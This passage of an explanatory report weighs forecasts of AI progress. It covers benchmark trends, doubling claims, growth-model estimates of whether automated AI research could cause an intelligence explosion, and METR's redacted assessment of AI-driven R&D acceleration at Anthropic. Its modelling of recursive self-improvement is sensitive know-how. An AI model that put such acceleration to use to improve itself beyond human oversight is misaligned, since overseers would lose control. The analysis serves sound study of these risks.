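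A panel that asked about substantial help from AI already has its answer, but some forecasts about these problems have stricter rules and may stay open for years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof seems to fail the first condition, because Alpöge directed the early work, though by his account Claude far outpaced him near the end. A question that depended on the prize money would also still be open. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, president of the institute that awards the prize, told the BBC that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided what to do.

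In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy forecast this progress better than most of the panels did. He reasoned that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and should therefore overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians laughed because he had only two data points, but his estimate now looks conservative. However, two points cannot show how large an error to expect, and people remember this extrapolation because it worked.

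### Trend lines and *AI 2027*

METR's long-run trend was also too slow. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-4, they would have reached about two hours by February 2026, but the low end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 5 hours. Forecasters who noticed in 2024 that the doublings were getting faster did better than those who trusted the longer record.

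*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a more mixed record because it predicted so many things. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025. At the end of the year the scores were 80.9%, still short of the prediction, and 72.6%, above it. In 2026 revenue overtook the scenario, while coding uplift lagged far behind it. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, one author had moved his median date for general AI later, to 2035, by November 2025. The group then moved its dates earlier again.

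The scenario's main claim, that AI will automate AI research during 2027, cannot be judged yet. Neither can Vinge's deadline of 2030 or Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If it does not happen, both groups will score almost perfectly, with little difference between them.

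### Which way the errors lean

Whether forecasts have tended to be too early or too late depends on what they were forecasting. The dates for human-level AI published from the 1950s to the 1970s were too early. Since 2021, forecasts of how AI will perform on tests and mathematical problems have usually been too late. Forecasts of what society will do with a technology have often been too early, including Kurzweil's forecasts about virtual reality and the forecast of public alarm about AI in 2025, though revenue forecasts are a large exception.

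Correcting every AI forecast by the size of the recent misses would be a mistake. Organisers choose benchmarks that current models fail, because nobody needs a forecast of a test that AI has already mastered. Rapid progress on such benchmarks produces large surprises, but few people write about the results when progress is slow and scores stay close to where they started. Commentators may also be exaggerating the recent underestimates, as earlier ones exaggerated the hype of the 1960s. Readers of AI Digest, who expected fast progress, overestimated progress on one of the five benchmarks.

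Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks also doesn't show who is right about an intelligence explosion. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Two forecasters can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean, as in Epoch AI's example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AI will take several decades. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions likewise had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risks.

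The Riemann proof is a harder case, because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to work on anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes this possibility seriously, but suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

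Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. Forecasters did fail to predict it, but a machine supplied much of the insight. If AI systems can also supply the new ideas that AI research needs, more of that research becomes grind, and forecasts based on computing power have support they lacked in 2012. But a computer could check the Riemann proof within a day, and researchers can test only some ideas about AI almost as cleanly, such as a way to train the same model with fewer chips. They have no such test for which questions are worth studying, and METR found the latest models weaker at that kind of judgement.

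## Whether growth in knowledge and technology can be extended

Nearly every forecast of explosive growth extends past growth, so readers have to ask whether anyone measured that growth and what could stop it. The broadest forecasts cover all human knowledge, which popular writers describe as doubling ever faster. Industry Tap's *Knowledge Doubling Curve* claims that knowledge doubled about once a century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War, that it now doubles every 13 months, and that it will one day double every 12 hours. The article credits the curve to the architect and futurist Buckminster Fuller and the 12-hour figure to IBM, but gives no data for either.

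### Where the doubling figures came from

Fuller drew curves of progress from real data. In *Profile of the Industrial Revolution*, he charted the rate at which people had discovered 92 chemical elements. The data are sound, but a count that stops at 92 can't keep doubling. In a talk reproduced in the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Accelerating Acceleration*, he described another curve, for the share of humanity living comfortably. He counted a family as comfortable if machines did as much work for it as 100 people would. His three data points were less than 1% in 1900, 4% after the Second World War and 28% in 1951. Extending the curve gave 100% in 2000, but more than a quarter of humanity still lived in extreme poverty that year.

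Many writers also credit Fuller with a timetable for the growth of knowledge, which counts all knowledge in AD 1 as one unit and puts the total at two units in 1500, four in 1750 and eight in 1900. Fuller claimed in *Critical Path* (1981) that know-how can only increase, but the timetable is older than the book. *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), on the blog Overweening Generalist, traces it to a 1973 study by the economist Georges Anderla for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Alvin Silverstein repeated it in a 1979 book on the prospects for immortality, where the novelist Robert Anton Wilson probably found it.

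Anderla's series continued with doublings in 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973. Wilson renamed the unit a "jesus". In *Right Where You Are Sitting Now*, he added two more doublings by 1982 because he saw no reason to think the acceleration had stopped. Silverstein had called the starting unit arbitrary. Nobody has counted what people knew in AD 1 or in 1500, so the early doublings can't be measurements.

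The figure in hours comes from IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a brochure promoting data-storage services. It predicted, without giving a source, that within four years the world's "information base" would double every 11 hours. At that rate, the number of bytes in the world would exceed the number of atoms in the Earth in less than seven weeks.

Analysts who tried to measure the world's data found much slower growth. *The Expanding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues, 2007) forecast that the data people created or copied each year would grow from 161 exabytes in 2006 to 988 in 2010 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). At that rate, the amount doubles about every 18 months, some 1,200 times as long as 11 hours. The storage company EMC (2011), which sponsored this research, put the total for 2011 at 1,800 exabytes and said the world's information was more than doubling every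 two years.

By then IBM's claim about data had become a claim about knowledge. *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours* (Dikian, 2011) quoted IBM's sentence about the "information base". Data and knowledge are very different. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted by Overweening Generalist, distinguished data, which describe the world, from knowledge, which he defined as using information to make judgements. A thousand copies of a film take up a thousand times as much storage as one, but contain nothing new to learn.

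### Counting papers

Scientific papers are closer to knowledge than stored bytes are. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, counted the scientific journals founded and found that the total grew tenfold every fifty years from about 1750, which means it doubled every 15 years. The total was about 100 by 1800, 1,000 by 1850 and 10,000 by 1900.

The growth rates found in more recent counts depend heavily on the method. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2015) sorted the references in papers published since 1980 by the year of the cited work. This gave growth of 8–9% a year from the interwar period onwards. However, scientists stop citing most old papers, which makes past output look smaller than it was. In 2021, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz combined publication counts from four databases that go back centuries, and found average growth of 4.1% a year.

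| What people counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Digital data created or copied, 2006–2010 (Gantz and colleagues, forecast) | 57% | 18 months |
| "Knowledge", 1967–1973 (Anderla) | 12% | 6 years |
| Cited references since the interwar period (Bornmann and Mutz) | 8–9% | 8–9 years |
| Journals founded since 1750 (Price) | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Publications in four databases (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz) | 4.1% | 17 years |

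The database count shows steady exponential growth, on average, over a very long period. That is impressive, but much slower than a doubling every 13 months.

Even a perfect count of papers would not measure knowledge. A proof of a famous conjecture counts as one paper, and so does a study that repeats an earlier result or reaches a wrong one. Universities that reward researchers for publishing more will get more papers, whether or not anyone learns more. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price estimated that the number of important discoveries doubled only about every 20 years, more slowly than the number of journals. The information scientist Staša Milojević later estimated how many distinct ideas a field contained from the variety of phrases in millions of article titles. The number of papers had grown exponentially, but the range of ideas had grown roughly in a straight line.

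Price expected growth to level off well within a century, because the number of scientists was doubling much faster than the population and would otherwise overtake it by then. He suspected that the slowdown had already begun, but papers have kept multiplying for another sixty years. His reasoning still applies to human researchers, but it would not apply to AI researchers, whose number depends on computing power and money.

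### More researchers for each improvement

Economists have measured the effort behind progress more directly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divided the growth rate of something measurable, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. It estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher pay would not be counted as more research.

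The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crops and medicines. Across the whole US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth had slowed somewhat. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or just over 5% a year. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, so the number of researchers must double in that time to keep growth constant.

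Some defend the claim that research productivity is constant by arguing that a richer economy makes more kinds of product, so each product gets no more research effort than before. Bloom and colleagues studied individual products, such as chips and corn, to rule this out.

Another reply is that percentage growth is the wrong measure of researchers' productivity. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in the economy rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. Adding one unit is 10% growth when the total is 10 but only 1% when the total is 100, so a team that adds one unit every year would seem to become ten times less productive over that span. If Philippon is right, researchers may be no less effective than before, but the case for explosive growth would also be weaker, since linear growth is slower than exponential.

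In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues used 46 years of data on US companies and found that the number of patents per researcher had increased. They also found that the link between patents and company growth had stayed fairly stable, and that the slowdown in growth came from changes unrelated to patenting. This casts doubt on the explanation Bloom and colleagues gave for the whole economy. But patents vary enormously in value, and the result does not explain why chips needed 18 times as many researchers.

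### When the curve will bend

Price expected science to follow an S-curve. The standard kind is the logistic curve, whose equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

where *A* is the amount so far, *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the initial growth rate. An exponential has the same equation without the bracket. When *A* is 5% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.95, so logistic growth is still 95% as fast as exponential growth from the same level. For example, suppose that something starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every year.

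| Year | Exponential, as % of the ceiling | Logistic, as % of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 9 | 512 | 84 |

After three years the curves differ by only about 7%, which is less than the error in many measurements of technology. Four years later, the exponential forecast is more than double the true value. Someone with only the first three years of data can't tell which curve the data follow, and a close fit to an exponential is no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

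Kurzweil and his critic Theodore Modis drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected lists of milestones from the Big Bang to the present. He had no direct measure of complexity, so he assumed that all the milestones were equally important and calculated the growth in complexity from the gaps between them. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results and chose the logistic, citing the quality of the fits and common sense. This curve implied that change was already at its fastest and would now slow down. It also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, though the spacing of a few dozen events is weak evidence for that.

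Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time. Whether this produces exponential growth depends on how much each new technology adds. If S-curves follow one another at regular intervals, the total grows exponentially when each ceiling is ten times as high as the last, and linearly when all the ceilings are the same height. If each ceiling is half as high as the last, the total never exceeds twice the first ceiling.

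The history of the chemical elements partly supports both views. Price noticed that discoveries slowed after the chemist Humphry Davy used electricity to isolate several elements in the early nineteenth century. They sped up again whenever chemists acquired a new technique, much as Kurzweil would expect. But there are still only 118 known elements, because there is a natural limit to how many can exist.

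Choosing an S-curve isn't enough either, because the estimated ceiling can be wrong. Modis expected internet use to level off at 72%, but it has since reached 92%. He and Alain Debecker had published a rule of thumb in 1994 that, when reasonably accurate data cover at least half of the growth, the true ceiling should be within 20% of the S-curve's estimate nine times out of ten. The true ceiling for internet use is at least 28% above his estimate. Forecasters need evidence for the height of any plateau they predict, as well as for any claim that no plateau is near.

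### A small exponent with large effects

The dispute about an intelligence explosion adds the possibility of growth that is faster than exponential. A single equation covers the main cases:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(1+*e*)

Here *A* is the level of technology and *e* determines how progress so far affects the growth rate. If *e* is zero, growth is exponential. As *A* rises, the growth rate falls if *e* is negative and increases if *e* is positive. The table shows *A* when it starts at 1 and *k* is 0.693 a year, so *A* doubles every year if *e* is zero.

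| Years | *e* = −0.2 | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 7.2 | 32 | 148 | No limit |

With *e* at 0.2, *A* would become infinite after about 7.2 years, so some limit missing from the equation would have to take effect first. After one year, though, the three paths differ by only about 5% from one to the next. Whether growth slows or explodes may thus depend on a difference too small to detect in early data.

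What determines *e*? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from the standard equation in growth economics:

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

*R* is the amount of research and *δ* is a constant. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the amount of research stays fixed, *e* is −*β* and progress slows. If AI systems do the research, better technology also means more research. Suppose that *R* grows in proportion to *A*^*η*. Then

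*e* = *λη* − *β*

This is positive when *r* = *λη*/*β* is greater than 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research effort. The AI Futures Model uses the same *r* for the number of times capability doubles when total research doubles.

The findings of Bloom and colleagues give rough values of *β*. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, so *β* is about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by just over 5% a year while productivity grew by less than 2%, so *β* is about 3. If doubling *A* also doubled the research workforce, and nobody duplicated anyone's work, *e* would be about 0.8 for chips and −2 for the economy. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, yet *e* is positive for chips, so a decline in research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion. The outcome also depends on the size of the decline and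 on whether better technology supplies more researchers, which has never yet been true of chips.

### Estimates for AI research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated *r* for AI software by comparing how fast software was improving with how fast research effort was growing. If software efficiency doubles every 12 months while effort doubles every 18, for example, *r* is 1.5. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, so *r* was probably above 1.

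Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely mainly on a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Each doubling of efficiency would take 11% less time than the last if *r* were 1.2 and 28% less if it were 1.9, provided that AI does all the research and extra researchers don't duplicate work. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in this range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

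The data behind this calculation are much weaker than it suggests. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent, regular data on software research are rare, and one of the areas it used instead was computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree mainly because all the studies so far have used flawed data and models. For language models, analysts have estimated the number of researchers from the number of published papers on language processing. Papers are a better measure of effort than of knowledge, but this count leaves out ideas that came from other parts of AI. If effort grew faster than the number of papers, *r* is lower than the estimate.

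Tadepalli objects to the model itself, which in its standard version assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress that the earlier studies combined. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do.

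An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. With Tadepalli's figure for how well one task can make up for another, AI that could do half the tasks would multiply research output by at most about 6, even with unlimited computing power. AI that could do 90% would raise the limit to about 370. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

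An explosion requires *r* to be above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of the simulations.

The 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast AI becomes more efficient. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by this speed, none of the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. The capability estimate is also uncertain, because it relies on METR's time horizons, which may not apply to real research, and on an assumption about how many research tasks are longer than any METR has tested.

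### The computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Those researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas and train new models, and a company could run short of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily a company could make up for such a shortage with more research labour.

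Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labour was a good substitute for computing power, so a huge AI workforce could keep accelerating progress with the same chips. The other version accounted for useful experiments getting larger as the leading models do. Labour and computing power then had to increase together, and extra researchers achieved little without more computing power. Whitfill and Wu caution that they had only limited data on research computing and wages. But better wage data would not settle which version is right, because that depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models.

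Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so, but a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Training runs may also be an obstacle, because the longest take three months or more and a faster research team can't skip them. Companies can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, though nobody knows how much progress that allows.

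*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* tries to allow for limited computing power and for AI systems getting smarter as they improve. It gives about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while, after the initial boost from automation. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, each doubling takes longer than the last at its median settings when better research taste is the only source of progress. These forecasts are not far apart, because although their central estimates differ, they all have wide ranges that include both acceleration and slowdown.

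The estimates are also less independent than they look. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which cites their earlier work, and Tadepalli thanks Davidson and two other members of that team for their comments. This overlap is normal in a small field and does not make the estimates wrong. But most of them adapt the same equation to the same scarce data, so each new value of *r* above 1 is not a separate confirmation. Some of the co-authors also work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them better information about AI research and a stake in how people see it.

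An explosion in AI software would not automatically speed up the rest of technology to the same extent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes research effort as a combination of thinking, *C*, and physical inputs such as laboratories and manual work, *P*:

research effort = *C*^*γ* × *P*^(1−*γ*)

If *γ* were 0.6 and AI provided a thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories, research effort would rise about 63-fold, without accounting for duplicated work or for ideas getting harder to find. That would still be an enormous change, but the extra research could take several years to lead to new technology.

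*r* also couldn't stay above 1 for ever, because there must be some limit to how efficient software can become. An intelligence explosion would therefore be the steep part of another S-curve. If the limit is only ten times today's efficiency, the acceleration would soon end, but if it is a million times higher, the limit would hardly matter to anyone living through the early stages. As with internet use, we can't tell how high the limit is from the early part of the curve.

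The rate of efficiency progress and the computing power experiments need are easier to measure than the ceiling, but AI companies hold most of the records. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they allocate computing power, how their researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than staff.

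## Evidence that only AI companies can see

A few companies hold most of the records that would show how much AI is speeding up AI research. Their employees use new models months before the public does and know how much computing power and staff time went into each one. Many also own shares whose price depends on what investors believe about AI. Independent forecasters have less to gain from any particular forecast, but they mostly rely on released models and company announcements.

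### What company leaders have forecast

Heads of AI companies tend to word their forecasts loosely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields "could come as early as 2026". He added that it might take much longer, so his forecast would not be proved wrong if no such AI appeared in 2026.

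Amodei was more definite in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Google's parent company reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, so the forecast was too early for the industry as a whole. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, and the forecast may have been right for parts of Anthropic.

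In October 2025 Altman announced two goals for OpenAI, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added that OpenAI might totally fail. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal, but it had never published criteria for what counts as an intern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards the second. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has given a forecast that is easier to check, about a 60% chance of fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028.

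Anthropic made its most consequential statement to investors. In the filing for its share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). To meet the threshold, overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But lawyers encourage companies to mention any conceivable risk.

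People inside AI companies have sometimes been right when outsiders were not. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that insiders had long warned that their private information pointed to fast progress, and that nobody should have been surprised when METR confirmed it in November 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

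But insiders may have held their beliefs before they saw the data, since people who already expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found or join an AI company. They also have a motive to make bold forecasts, which attract investors and recruits. That motive fits less well with Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that has set itself a warning threshold even has a reason to understate its progress and report that it is still just below the threshold.

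### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best way round this problem so far has been to let an outsider look at the data. METR examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, surveys, counts of code, and Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

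Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this judgement on everything they saw. The main public evidence for it is a narrower calculation, which gave a ratio of 1.9.

1. Anthropic combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, using its own version of an index designed by Epoch AI.
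2. METR places the models on a timeline. For a model that Anthropic never released, a useful date is the day it became available to most employees.
3. METR compares how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

If the score had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis can change the ratio further.

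| Choice of data or method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The second figure comes from the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The third is in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

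The last row has a wide range because an index of test scores has no natural unit. If a point near the top of the scale represented only 60% as much real progress as a point lower down, the 19 recent points would equal 11.4 of the earlier ones, and the ratio would fall to 1.14. METR considered most of the alternative assumptions roughly equally consistent with the data.

The ratio also depends on the earlier period. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. If the normal pace was 12.5 points a year instead of 10, the ratio is about 1.5. This could also explain why the figure is lower when other companies' models are included.

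*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, had asked whether that model's large gain was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Outsiders, who had data only on public models, could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old pace. METR could also include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and these made a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

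### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Progress could speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, so a faster trend alone is not enough to support Good's argument. METR ruled out one such reason, faster growth in computing power. Anthropic kept using more computing power to train its models, but the rate of growth did not increase.

Other causes are harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New methods that people invent can also raise the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in public data on three of four measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The ideal test would compare Anthropic with a company that had the same staff and chips but no AI assistance, and no such company exists.

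METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not 80% of the progress itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree with one another about AI's share.

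METR heard that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom makes important contributions by itself. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas. This kind of help could double the pace of research once and then provide no further speedup. An intelligence explosion requires the faster research to produce models that speed up research further.

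METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, calculates by simple extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecast dates earlier in response. Both extrapolations depend on the bottlenecks, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version of the report.

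### What Anthropic removed

The full assessment was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered.

METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders can't weigh this evidence themselves or compare it with other evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgement, in its words, "much more than would be ideal".

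Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR is worried about.

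This is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker reason to hide the size of the speedup, which reveals much less about how to achieve it. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Competitors might learn something from those estimates too, but readers can't judge how much without seeing them.

Two versions of an earlier document give some idea of what redaction can conceal. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than double. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators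 in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was the one occasion when an outsider could compare a company's public claim with its private one, and the public claim was more modest, so a reader who discounts everything an AI company publishes as hype would have moved further from the truth.

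METR has a reason to avoid offending the companies it evaluates. It runs on donations and takes no payment from them, but it discloses that they give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. An evaluator that embarrassed a company might lose that access. In this case, METR published a conclusion that went against its team's expectations and criticised Anthropic's public report, which is some evidence that it was not lenient with Anthropic.

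### Feeling faster and being faster

Much of the inside evidence about the speedup comes from asking staff. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff used emoji to vote in informal Slack polls on how much faster the best internal model made them. The average answer was about 12 times, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is different from a company's rate of progress.

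Both figures could be roughly right. If AI makes half of a researcher's job 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for chips, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. A few extreme answers can also inflate an average. An earlier Anthropic system card, which wunan discusses on the forum LessWrong, gave a median speedup of 2 for heavy users and a mean above 3.

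METR's best-known experiment is the main reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. Second Thoughts reports that the programmers listed 246 tasks of an hour or two from their own work and estimated how long each would take. METR then chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers recorded their screens, reported their times, and estimated how much time AI had saved them.

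Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the study's results. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The experiment shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it but felt like 80, so the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same bias would only reduce the figure of 12 to 8. Unless Anthropic's staff misjudge their speed far more than these programmers did, most of the gap between 12 and 2 has to come from the work that AI doesn't speed up.

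By early 2026, METR's newer data showed a small speedup, of 1.04 to 1.2, instead of a slowdown, and METR considered even that an underestimate. The original finding therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and to experts working on code they knew well, and isn't evidence that AI slows programmers down today. The finding that people misjudge their own speed still applies, although nobody has measured how large the error is with current models.

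Counting code avoids the problem of self-report but doesn't measure the code's quality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that AI more than doubled what each researcher gets done, given standard economic models and code of the same quality and length as before. In a simple model of this kind, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and output rises by a factor of 1.6. Kwa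 notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. *My picture of the present in AI*, written from outside the companies, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster by the spring of 2026, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

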